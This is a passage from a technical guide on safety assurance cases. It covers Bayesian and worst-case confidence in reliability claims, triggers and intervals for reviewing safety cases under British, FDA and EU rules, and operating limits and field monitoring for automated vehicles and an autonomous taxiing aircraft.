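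But the penalty has a serious side effect, which is that any steady rate of violations, however low, eventually drives belief towards zero. A clean window adds ten to the favourable count, and a single violation removes a twelfth of that count. If one frame in 100 is a violation, the favourable count levels off at between 1,100 and 1,200 while the total evidence keeps growing. After 10,000 frames, or about six minutes at 30 frames a second, belief is down to 9%, though the detector did well enough in 99% of the frames. Bayes' rule would give 98%.

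That rule would be right for a claim that violations never happen, but most claims allow some, and the rule doesn't include a tolerance bound. It seems better to separate the alarm from the estimate, using a CUSUM or a similar method to react promptly and the pooled counts to estimate confidence. Herd and Heinemann partly address this by suggesting action only if a drop in confidence persists. Another option is to count a violation only when the rate over a long stretch of driving exceeds its bound.

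Pooling the counts of cones from the tests with the counts of frames from the windows also mixes two different quantities. The monitor counts a frame with no cones as a success, so confidence in the cone detector could rise while the car drives along a road with no cones. This is the same mistake as counting taxi operations in which nobody needed failover.

Herd and Heinemann assume that the windows are independent, which is implausible when a ten-frame window may last a third of a second. One badly placed cone can spoil several windows in a row, and an easy stretch of road can produce hundreds of clean ones. If ten successive frames contain only as much information as one, the uncertainty after a clean window should be 0.67 instead of 0.17. Herd and Heinemann plan to model the correlation in later work.

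*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that wrongly assuming test results are independent sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes a claim dangerously optimistic. It also describes situations in which a system with no failures earns less confidence than one with some, presumably because strongly clustered results would also produce long runs of successes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) derives confidence bounds that allow for such correlation.

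### Assuming only what an assessor can defend

Bayes' rule needs a starting distribution, called a prior. With plenty of data the prior hardly matters, but safety-critical systems seldom fail, so it can determine the result. An assessor might be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the developers met their target", based on how the developers built and checked the system. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Littlewood, Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others, finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the data arrive.

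*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. The claim is that the cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013. By the rule of three, 95% confidence in this claim requires 275 million miles without a death. Suppose that, before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have thoroughly verified the cars' simple backup systems.

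The worst prior that fits this belief has only two points. It places 90% of the probability exactly at the developers' target, and 10% just above the claimed bound, where miles without a death do least to rule it out. The number of miles needed is then

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

where c is the confidence required, θ is the assessor's prior confidence, p is the claimed bound and ε is the developers' target. With θ at 90% this comes to 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. With θ at 10% it is 476 million, well above it. For the fleet that needed twelve and a half years without an event to support its claim, a 90% belief of the same kind would shorten the wait to about three.

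The method doesn't always require more evidence, but it makes the case depend explicitly on θ, which then needs its own argument. Failure-free operation can never support a claim stricter than the developers' target, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower failure rates except a limit on the best rate possible.

A prior that seems neutral can make strong assumptions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider software that needs a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of values and take the worst case within each range, the requirement rises to 46,861. The tenfold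 difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution inside the ranges, for which an assessor would rarely have any evidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference can require a great deal of evidence after a failure. After one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of about one death per 243 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. They need so many because the death changes the worst-case prior, which now places 90% of the probability at the best rate the assessor considers possible. That rate is one death per million billion miles, which would make even a single death almost incredible. The assessor may have given the figure little thought, since it made no difference before any deaths had occurred.

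Confidence in a claim also depends on how much detail the failure log records. A monitor that decides when a car should brake can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an assessor who has set a lower limit on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each type of failure. If the log records the type, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of good operation restores it, because a monitor that met its target might almost never fail in that way. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can return to 95% confidence after enough successes, but only because the log omits information that would justify doubt. The remedy is to record the type of every failure and to find evidence for a lower limit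 on the rate of each type.

The worst-case prior also depends on the question. A prior that gives the least confidence in a bound on the failure rate may not give the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer the other always gives an optimistic result.

A claim about a limited period is much easier to support than one about a system's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with airliners. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, with perhaps 1,000 test flights before approval. Those test flights can't support a claim about every future flight, but together with evidence from development they may support one about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next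 six months with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues later worked out the mathematics of such staged deployment for self-driving cars.

### How much old evidence still counts

Adding new counts to old ones assumes that both describe the same system. The operators relaxed failover after the 32 taxiing tests. If failover now works only 60% of the time, it will take 64 new operations for the pooled estimate to come within five percentage points of the true rate. If there had been 320 earlier tests with the same success rate, it would take 640, because the pooled estimate reflects a change more slowly when there is more earlier evidence.

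A simple remedy is to multiply the old counts by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.25, the tests count as 6 successes and 2 failures, and the ten new operations bring the mean to 0.67 instead of 0.714. Herd and Heinemann's discount for stale evidence similarly lets uncertainty grow again. The weight is hard to justify, because a team that likes its old results can always argue for a high one.

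Zhao and colleagues use a belief instead of a weight. The belief is the assessor's confidence that the new version, or the new city, is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

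The last figure is more than the old version needed in total, because the assessor had a strong belief that the old version met its target but has only a comparison to go on for the new one. If the old version's record is extremely long, the number of new miles required starts to rise again, because the most pessimistic explanation for the record is then that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is worse.

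Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a car that has driven in a city through a winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

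That exchange rate needs checking before anyone relies on it. The reported worst-case confidence with no winter evidence and 200 clean summer scenarios is 84.4%. But a prior with 80% of its probability at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 20% just above 1 in 1,000, meets all the stated conditions and gives a lower figure, 82.7%. The general conclusion that old evidence should count, but for much less than its face value, doesn't depend on the exact number.

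### What a single confidence number can hide

The ten taxi operations, with their four failures, show how far the methods can disagree. The last row of the table is for an assessor who keeps only two facts from the test results: a 53% chance that failover works at least 3 times in 4, and a failure rate that is never below 10%.

| What the number measures | After the tests | After 4 failures in 10 operations |
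|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of how often failover works | 75% | 71% |
| Probability that it works at least 3 times in 4 | 53% | 32% |
| Belief in subjective logic, with the penalty | 71% | 45% |
| Worst-case confidence that it works at least 3 times in 4 | 53% | 5% |

Someone could call any of these "confidence in failover". G2 claims that failover works at least 3 times in 4, and the second row shows that the odds of this being true were never much better than even, because 24 successes in 32 is exactly the claimed rate, with no margin. The first row looks reassuring because it falls by only four points, and an engineer who saw only the 75% could easily take it for strong support.

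The number also doesn't show what the calculation left out. All four rows treat the ten operations as independent and assume that each one called for failover. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in a case can't be reduced to one measurement. They separately assess how well the evidence and argument support the claims, which objections people have raised and how they were answered, and which doubts remain. They calculate probabilities only for a case whose argument is already sound, so that a high figure can't make up for a flawed step in the argument.

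*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that numbers can be manipulated too, making weak arguments look rigorous. A team that wanted to keep taxiing could report the first row, give the old tests full weight and count operations in which nobody needed failover. Each choice might look reasonable alone. To make this harder, the team should choose the formula, the prior and the weight for old evidence before the data arrive, and should always publish the raw counts next to the result. In this case, the counts are 8 failures in 32 tests before the change and 4 in 10 operations after it.

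## Review dates, triggering events and changes agreed in advance

A team that chooses its formula before the data arrive should also decide in advance what will require it to reopen the case. A trigger can be a date, such as 1 March each year, or an event, such as fitting a new camera. It can also be an observation, such as a failure count reaching its alarm threshold. Most cases need all three types, because each misses things that the others catch.

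### What each kind of trigger misses

An event trigger can prompt a review before a change can cause any harm. If an engineer wants a different camera on the taxiing aircraft, the old camera can stay in place until the assurance case covers the new one. But the trigger works only if someone recognises the event as a change. Gradual changes don't produce a change request, for example when paint fades or operators let the system use a doubtful position estimate slightly longer each month. A supplier may also alter a component without changing its part number.

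A crossed threshold can trigger a review before anyone knows the cause. Worn paint, fog and a dirty lens all raise the count of hidden centrelines, and the operator can find out later which it was. But thresholds miss problems that nobody measures, and they are slow to reveal a change when events are rare. If the new camera fails only in snow, its indicators will show no problem until winter.

Of the three, only a scheduled review can pick up assumptions with no indicator, new research findings and gaps in the list of triggers, but these may go unnoticed until the review date. Some assumptions have a known expiry date, like the planned lifetime of the Magnox reactors, and these need their own review dates.

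### How often to review

Suppose that changes which invalidate the case arrive at random, m of them a year on average, and that only a review every T years finds them. A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 years. With m changes a year,

share of time the case is invalid ≈ m × T / 2

With one change in four years and yearly reviews, this is 0.25 × 1 / 2, or about 12%, which is more than six weeks a year. The formula counts some time twice when two changes fall between the same two reviews. The exact version is

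share of time = 1 − (1 − e^(−mT)) / (mT)

If indicators catch a share c of the changes immediately, only m × (1 − c) a year are left for reviews to find. Indicators that catch four in five changes reduce the 12% to about 2.5%. Without indicators, the team would need to review the case about every ten weeks to achieve the same result.

| Time between reviews | Invalid, with reviews alone | Invalid, if indicators catch four in five at once |
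|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 12% | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 43% | 12% |
| 10 years | 63% | 21% |

The table uses the exact formula. For ten years and reviews alone, the simple one gives 125%, so it is safe only when m × T is well below 1. Within that range, a team can turn it round to get an interval from the share of time f that it is willing to accept:

T = 2f / (m × (1 − c))

For f = 5%, the interval is about five months without indicators and two years with them.

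The weakest input is m. A team might estimate it from the case's own history, but if that history contained two invalidating changes in eight years, the 95% range for the true rate would be from about one in 33 years to nearly one a year. The review interval for f = 5%, without indicators, could then be from six weeks to more than three years. The history also omits every change that past reviews missed.

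The formula also assumes that each review finds every fault and that repairs are instant. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding a given fault, the average wait to find it triples from 6 months to 18, and the case is invalid about 31% of the time instead of 12%. If the team takes three months to fix each fault, that adds about six percentage points to the share of time the case is invalid, more than twice what remained after adding the indicators. Setting deadlines for the work that follows a trigger can therefore matter more than reviewing more often.

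The formula can also fail because of when changes happen. A company that makes its big changes each spring, just after the annual review, leaves them unexamined for almost a full year, which nearly doubles the share. Practical drift is gradual and has no single date, so a reviewer has to compare this year's operation with the approved baseline as well as with last year's.

Finally, risk depends on why a case is invalid as well as for how long. Either a small error in the traffic figures or a failure of the emergency brakes can invalidate a case, so a team may want a separate m and f for serious faults like the brake failure.

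### Four sets of British rules

Actual rules vary a great deal. The table compares *Safety cases* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for its inspectors; *RA 1205*, from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA); *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*; and *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019), from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), for air traffic services.

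| Field | Longest interval | Events | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | 10 years, unless the operator has a robust justification | Ageing, operating experience, new standards or a change in operation can bring the review forward | The operator, but the regulator can direct a review |
| Military aircraft | 12 months | Twelve listed changes, and a new duty holder | The owner of the case, after consulting others |
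| Offshore oil and gas | 5 years | The operator must revise the case "when appropriate", including for any material change | The operator, but the regulator can direct a review and must accept material changes |
| Air traffic services | None, because each change has its own case | Every planned change | The authority chooses which cases to examine |

A nuclear operator also has to assess each modification as it happens, so the ten-year review has to find only what that process missed. This makes the interval less alarming than it looks next to the earlier calculation, in which ten-yearly reviews left a case invalid 63% of the time. Finding what was missed requires a wide scope, and ONR's guide lists ten factors to cover, from plant design and ageing to safety culture and experience at other plants, condensed from the 14 set out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Like the IAEA,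 the guide accepts a rolling programme, in which the operator reviews different topics at different intervals and draws the results together every ten years.

A review on this scale takes years. In ONR's typical timetable, the operator has a plan about two years before submitting the review, ONR gives its decision about a year after submission, and the operator finishes the last improvements about two years after that. But if the review reveals a major shortfall, ONR expects the operator to act immediately, "irrespective of whether the review is complete".

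Revising an offshore case doesn't restart the five years to its next thorough review. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains in *Thorough Reviews* that its inspectors assess only the parts of the case that a revision affects, so the five years still run from the last full assessment or thorough review. ONR, the nuclear regulator, will count a revised case as the periodic review, and restart the ten years, if the work covered everything that a periodic review should. In general, it seems right that only a review of the whole case should restart the period, since otherwise a company that made a small revision every four years would never have to do one.

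The military list includes some easily forgotten points at which the owner should review the case: when the wider aviation industry adopts a new safety technology, when anyone proposes to change the aircraft's retirement date, and after an accident or before a return to flying. The Ministry of Defence's general guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), sets no interval and leaves the timing to each project's safety plan. It lists nine kinds of change that warrant a revision, including contracting out safety work and using a system beyond its design life. It also recommends trying to refute the case throughout the system's life. If people find evidence against an accepted argument, they should question "the validity of the whole Safety Case", and may have to take the system out of service.

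Much depends on who decides whether an event triggers a review. Under regulation 24, a material change offshore has no effect until the operator has sent the revised case to the regulator, normally at least three months ahead, and the regulator has accepted it. Official guidance, quoted by the trade body OEUK, describes a material change as one likely to alter "the basis on which the original safety case was accepted". HSE's *Material change to a safety case* gives examples such as a new owner, a major change of contractor and an extension beyond the design life. The operator decides whether a change is material, although HSE may challenge the decision, and it is also the operator that has to wait if the change is material. OEUK's worked examples each include a default answer, which probably helps because a manager who departs from it has to explain why.

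Air traffic rules partly avoid this conflict of interest. Under a European rule set out in EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), a service provider must tell the authority about any planned change to its functional system, meaning its equipment, procedures and people. The authority then decides whether to examine the safety argument. The CAA guidance describes choosing by risk, which combines the danger of the change with the likelihood that the safety case contains errors. The provider must wait for approval of any change the authority selects, and can make other changes once it has completed its own safety case. The provider can still misjudge what counts as a change, but it doesn't decide which changes are important. The process covers only planned changes, so monitoring has to catch drift.

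### Changes agreed in advance

Waiting months for approval is tolerable for an oil platform that changes every few years, but it is a bigger obstacle for a medical device whose maker wants to retrain its AI model every quarter. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main law on medical devices, allowing the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without another submission.

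The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance limits and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

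In an invented example, a company sells software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Its plan describes one change, which is to retrain the model on images from two more makes of scanner. The protocol requires a test on 400 scans with bleeding and 1,000 without, none of which the developers have used for training. The new version must find at least 90% of the bleeds and raise false alarms on at most 8% of the other scans. If it fails either requirement, the company keeps the old version and records the failure.

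This plan would not cover detecting blood clots as well, or reading children's scans with software approved only for adults. The company would have to assess either change under the ordinary rules and would normally need a new submission. Changing the plan itself, including making an acceptance limit easier to meet, would generally need one too. Otherwise a manufacturer whose update had failed its test could lower the limit.

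The acceptance limits need the same care as any other tolerance bound. If retraining has reduced the true detection rate from 92% to 88%, the new version still has about a one-in-eight chance of finding at least 90% of the 400 bleeds and passing. The company could instead require 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, but then a version that is still as good as the original, at 92%, would pass only about one time in three. Raising that to four times in five would take about 1,300 scans with bleeding. A company that can't get that many scans has to decide whether it would rather risk passing a worse version or rejecting one as good as the original, and it should decide before the FDA approves the plan.

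A limit relative to the previous version would be worse. If each update may be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall ten points over ten updates without any of them failing a test. Congress guarded against a similar problem between products. Many devices reach the American market through comparison with an existing device, and section 515C permits comparison only with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan. A company can do the same for its own updates by testing each one against the original version as well as the current one.

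The FDA accepted this approach before the law provided for it. In February 2020 it authorised software that uses AI to guide people taking ultrasound images of the heart, and the manufacturer's application included a change control plan. There is much less public evidence about how devices perform after several updates, because a manufacturer that follows its plan records the changes in its own files and doesn't have to make a new submission for each one. This is a drawback of the system, and regularly publishing the test results for each update would reduce it.

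### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment") and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

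Under both systems, manufacturers benefit from predicting their changes, but the systems differ mainly in who checks the prediction. The FDA reviews the plan before the device is sold, whereas providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring. A provider could therefore be tempted to describe future changes so broadly that almost any update counts as foreseen. To prevent this, an authority or independent reviewer would have to treat vaguely described changes as unforeseen. For example, "retraining to improve accuracy" is too vague because it covers nearly any update. An auditor can test a description such as "monthly retraining on new applications, with no change in the inputs and at most a 2-point difference in error rates between men and women".

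The duties for the listed uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start in August 2028, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will read the definition. General-purpose models have separate rules. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with the provider's duties, so a firm that buys hiring software and retrains it needs this trigger on its own list.

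Neither the American plan nor the European definition covers changes in the world around the system. If a hospital starts to treat much older patients, the evidence for its scan-reading software may no longer apply, even though the software hasn't been modified. The assurance case therefore needs an indicator that detects such changes.

### A trigger list

A trigger without an owner, a deadline and an interim action tends to produce an entry in a log and little else. For the taxiing aircraft, the list could look like this (the deadlines are invented):

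| Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months since the last full review | Safety manager | The anniversary | Normal operation, but pilots taxi manually if the date passes |
| New camera, software version or supplier | Chief engineer | Before first use | Keep the old version |
| New airport or taxi route | Operations manager | Before first use | Pilots taxi manually there |
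| Runway excursion | Safety manager | First findings in 24 hours, review in 30 days | The whole fleet taxis manually |
| Failover failures reach the alarm threshold | Chief engineer | 7 days | Manual taxiing at dusk and in low visibility |
| Hidden centrelines reach the alarm threshold | Operations manager | 7 days | Manual taxiing on the affected runway |
| Accident or safety notice involving a similar system | Safety manager | 14 days | Normal operation, unless the same cause is plausible here |
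| Tenth minor change since the last full review | Chief engineer | 60 days | No more minor changes |
| New head of operations | The new head | 90 days | Normal operation |

The owner is identified by job title, so the duty passes to the next person in the post when somebody leaves. The interim actions serve as temporary operating limits, which the operator applies before anyone knows whether the case is at fault. Reviewers can then take their time without leaving the aircraft at risk, and the operations department has a reason to want the review finished.

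The first row also states what happens if nobody does the work. Without such a default, a late review has no consequences for the organisation. Offshore law has a strong version of this default. The regulator can suspend a case if it doesn't accept the revisions it ordered, and the installation must not operate during the suspension.

The tenth-change trigger addresses the combined effect of many modifications. ONR lists giving too little attention to this effect as a symptom of a poor safety case. Ten is an arbitrary number, and a team with a fault tree could instead trigger the review once the changes have used up, say, half the margin.

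### Reviews that find nothing

A scheduled review can become a formality. If a case becomes invalid once every four years on average, the chance that ten annual reviews in a row find nothing is only about 8%. A team with that record should ask whether its system is that stable or whether its reviewers have stopped looking for problems.

The Nimrod safety case had been a paper exercise. According to the inquiry findings in ONR's guide, operators at the aircraft's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know that the original case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's site. A review schedule would not have helped much, because the people who knew how crews flew and maintained the aircraft in practice were not involved in the safety case. The MAA's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes a related problem, that all too often a case is a store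 of evidence without an argument to connect it. Reviewers can confirm every year that such a store is complete without learning whether the aircraft is safe.

The choice of reviewers is probably the easiest thing to improve. HSE suggests including staff who neither operate the installation nor maintain its safety case. The MAA, by contrast, dropped its requirement for annual independent assurance of each case in September 2022, as its *Transitional Arrangements of the RA 1200 Series* (2022) records. The duty holder now chairs the yearly review. This has some merit, since the duty holder has the power to ground the aircraft and may learn more by leading the review than by reading someone else's report. But the duty holder also has a flying programme to deliver, and an outsider risks less by asking awkward questions.

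ONR warns that a review should not be "an assertion of the safety of extant processes and procedures". One way to avoid this is to start with checks outside the document that could show that the case is wrong. The reviewers could ask operators how they handle a doubtful position estimate before showing them what the case assumes. They could also choose five assumptions at random and check them.

### Triggers that go off too often

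The opposite problem is a list so sensitive that people stop taking it seriously, as the train drivers did with their buzzer. Suppose an organisation logs 40 changes a year and one change every four years invalidates the case. An engineer who approves every change without reading it will be right 159 times out of 160, and this experience will seem to confirm that the triggers are a waste of time.

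Operators may also fail to follow strict review rules. In 2004, Britain's regulators for onshore chemical sites reported little sign that operators were reviewing their safety reports in response to changes, although the first reports were several years old. Many operators were also unclear about the minimum requirements, and a vague trigger is easy to ignore because nobody can show that it has been met.

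A short screening step is usually a better way to reduce the workload than deleting triggers, which might remove the one that catches the important change. Within a few days, someone compares the change with the claims and assumptions in the case and writes down which ones it could affect. If it could affect any, a full review follows; otherwise, they record the reason for not doing one. The air traffic authorities do something similar for planned changes when they select cases by risk.

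Nobody looks again at the changes that screening clears, so a second engineer should review a random sample of them in full, perhaps one in ten. With 40 changes a year, that is four extra reviews. These will rarely catch the one bad change in 160, but they will show whether the person doing the screening reads each change before clearing it.

A team can also narrow a trigger whose reviews have never found a problem, but it should first check how much evidence it has. If a trigger has gone off 30 times and every full review found the case still valid, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/30 at 95% confidence, so as many as one in ten such events could still make the case invalid. Thirty clean reviews are therefore far too few to justify narrowing a trigger for changes to the braking software. The team can still drop a trigger for changes to the colour of the cabin lights, because nothing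 in the argument depends on that colour.

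## Operating limits and procedures that carry the case into daily use

The interim actions in a trigger list are operating limits that end when the review does. A case also needs permanent limits, because people must act to keep many of its assumptions true.

### From an assumption to an instruction

No pilot can obey assumption A1 in the taxiing case, because it describes a long-run rate and a pilot decides about one operation at a time. The operator has to turn it into something a pilot can check (the figures are invented):

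| Step | For the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|
| Claim | Something hides the centreline on at most 5 automatic taxi operations in 100 |
| Limit | Automatic taxiing only in visibility of at least 600 metres, on runways whose paint has passed inspection in the past 90 days |
| Procedure | The pilot reads the latest visibility report and the inspection date, and switches the system on only if both are within the limit |
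| Record | Both readings, the time of the check, whether the pilot used the system, and whether the camera lost the centreline |
| Action on breach | The pilot taxis manually, or takes over if visibility falls on the way, and reports it |

The limit depends on the further claim that the camera will rarely lose the centreline when visibility and paint are this good. The last item in the record tests that claim and feeds the indicator for A1. Suppose the fleet makes 400 automatic taxi operations a month and the camera normally loses the centreline on 3% of them, or 12. An alarm set at 20 such operations a month would go off falsely about once in four years, and would take about two months on average to detect a rise to the 5% bound.

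The record also helps the operator tell a wrong limit from an ignored one, which a log with only a tick for "check done" couldn't do. If pilots followed the procedure and the camera still lost the centreline too often, the limit is wrong and the case needs repair. If pilots used the system in fog, the limit may be fine, and the operator has to find out why they ignored it.

Missing entries can hide a breach, because crews are most likely to skip the paperwork when something has gone wrong. If the log covers 340 of the 400 operations and shows that the camera lost the centreline on 12 of them, the rate looks like 3.5%. But if the camera also lost the centreline on 10 of the 60 missing operations, the true rate is 5.5%. The share of operations with a complete record therefore needs its own threshold.

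### Why limits come in layers

Nuclear operators rarely rely on a single limit. American regulations require every power reactor to have technical specifications, a set of binding operating rules derived from the plant's safety analysis. These are typical figures for the pressure of the cooling water in one common design, the Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor:

| Level | Pressure (pounds per square inch) | What happens there |
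|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | About 2,235 | The control system keeps the pressure steady |
| Automatic shutdown | About 2,385 | The protection system stops the chain reaction |
| Safety valves | About 2,485 | The valves open to release steam |
| Safety limit | 2,735 | The operator must shut down, and may restart only with the regulator's permission |

The gap between normal operation and automatic shutdown allows for ordinary fluctuations, which would otherwise keep stopping the plant. The gap between shutdown and the safety limit allows for instrument errors, signal delays, and the heat the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. There is a further gap above the safety limit, which is 110% of the cooling system's design pressure, because builders test the system at 125% before it first runs.

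The specifications also set limiting conditions for operation, which are the minimum equipment and performance that the plant needs to keep running. If the plant stops meeting one of these conditions, the operator has a limited time to fix the problem. For example, if one of two redundant sets of emergency cooling pumps fails, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before having to shut down. The time is limited because the plant, though still safe, has lost its protection against a second failure.

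Engineers can calculate the gaps for the taxiing aircraft in the same way. Suppose its wheels leave the runway when it is 18 metres off the centreline, and the position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres. In the worst credible case, the aircraft veers off at an angle of 10 degrees, the brakes take a second to respond, and a wet runway limits deceleration to 2 metres per second squared. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a,

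sideways movement while stopping = (v × t + v² / 2a) × sin(10°)

At 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, this is 9.4 metres. Emergency braking must therefore begin by the time the aircraft appears to be 18 − 2 − 9.4 = 6.6 metres off the centreline. If the aircraft normally stays within 3 metres, a warning can be set at, say, 5 metres, and the number of warnings is a useful leading indicator.

Suppose the operators, tired of unnecessary stops, raise the braking point to 8 metres. In the worst case, the aircraft ends up 19.4 metres out, which is off the runway. But if it veers at only 5 degrees and the position estimate is accurate, it stops 12.7 metres out, and the change seems harmless. This is how practical drift uses up a margin, so the reason for each gap should appear next to the limit, where anyone proposing to change the number will see it.

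The limits also depend on each other. At 30 knots the sideways movement rises to 13 metres, so braking would have to begin at 3 metres, the edge of the normal range. A manager who wants faster taxiing may not realise that raising the speed limit also changes the distance at which braking must begin.

### The operational design domain

Engineers call the operating limits of an automated vehicle its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself, such as types of road, speeds and weather. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, for example, works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked.

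Some limits come directly from the risk calculation. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the BMW system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. In one of their illustrative scenarios, something intrudes into the car's lane from a congested lane beside it, and the simulated rate of injuries is about ten times the budget for the whole system. They limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in neighbouring lanes, with the limit chosen so that the risk stays within the budget. A lower top speed would also have solved the problem, but it would have made the system much less useful.

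Software enforces that limit, so nobody has to remember it. But the vehicle also has to detect when it is leaving its domain, which can be difficult. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a car approved only for motorways that meets a lane closure and follows the diversion onto a minor road. The car must detect that it is no longer on a motorway, even though it followed the traffic correctly.

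Where a car can't measure a condition directly, it needs a proxy. One example in the guidance is the rain sensor for the windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their rapid setting in lighter rain than the domain's limit, so a car that treats rapid wiping as the boundary reacts slightly before the rain reaches that limit, which is safer than reacting late.

Simplified boundaries need checking. The guidance gives the example of a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, and suggests that it could use the simpler rule of winds below 12 km/h. If the wind averaged 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h, the simpler rule would let the drone fly outside its domain, unless its wind reading also captured the gusts.

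A vehicle near a boundary may also switch repeatedly between "inside" and "outside". Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating it as outside for a minimum period. For instance, the drone could stop at 12 km/h and resume only after five minutes below 10 km/h.

Once a vehicle is outside its operating domain, it can return, hand over to a person or follow another strategy that minimises the risk, such as stopping. A submersible that has gone too deep can easily return, but a car may be unable to if a change in the weather has put it outside its domain. Handing over takes longer than designers might expect. Hawkins and colleagues report that it has taken a driver around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering, and a car at 60 km/h travels nearly 600 metres in that time. A procedure that measures only how soon the driver touches the wheel would miss most of the delay.

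Two indicators follow from this. The first counts how often the system switches on outside its domain. This should never happen, so one event is enough to trigger an investigation. The second measures how long the vehicle continues to drive itself after leaving its domain. As with missed pedestrians, the vehicle's own log isn't enough, so both must be checked against outside data, such as weather records and road maps.

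### Monitoring cars in the field

Werling and colleagues recommend monitoring customers' automated cars after release, partly because the cars may themselves change the mix of traffic situations. The aim is to find deviations from expected behaviour before they cause harm, and to have precautions ready.

The chapter "Field Monitoring and Road Clearance" gives the example of minimal risk manoeuvres, in which the car brings itself to a safe state, usually a stop, because it can't continue and the driver hasn't taken over. A dedicated team analyses every such manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If unexpected clusters appear in a region or on a stretch of road, criteria fixed in advance require the company to shut the system down there immediately. The chapter doesn't define road clearance, but in this example it seems to mean permission to use the system on a particular road, which the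 company can withdraw without switching the system off across the whole fleet.

The criteria are the important part, and Werling and colleagues don't publish any. Suppose the company monitors 1,000 stretches of road and each has one manoeuvre every ten months on average. If two in a month were enough to close a road, about five roads would close every month by chance alone. With a threshold of three, about two would close by chance each year.

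Werling and colleagues report that all parameters of the BMW system are within expected norms, but they don't give the parameters or the distance driven. They also warn that they sometimes chose clear examples over realistic ones. The framework is therefore good evidence of how BMW thinks a company should monitor its cars, but weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, already requires this kind of monitoring. A broader UN assessment method combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and in-service monitoring and reporting. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain that in-service monitoring and reporting is meant to cover a system's whole life, including any software updates it receives on the road. But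 the UN working party hadn't supplied the methods or tools to apply its approach. A European project called CERTAIN is due to develop a method for the monitoring part by 2028.

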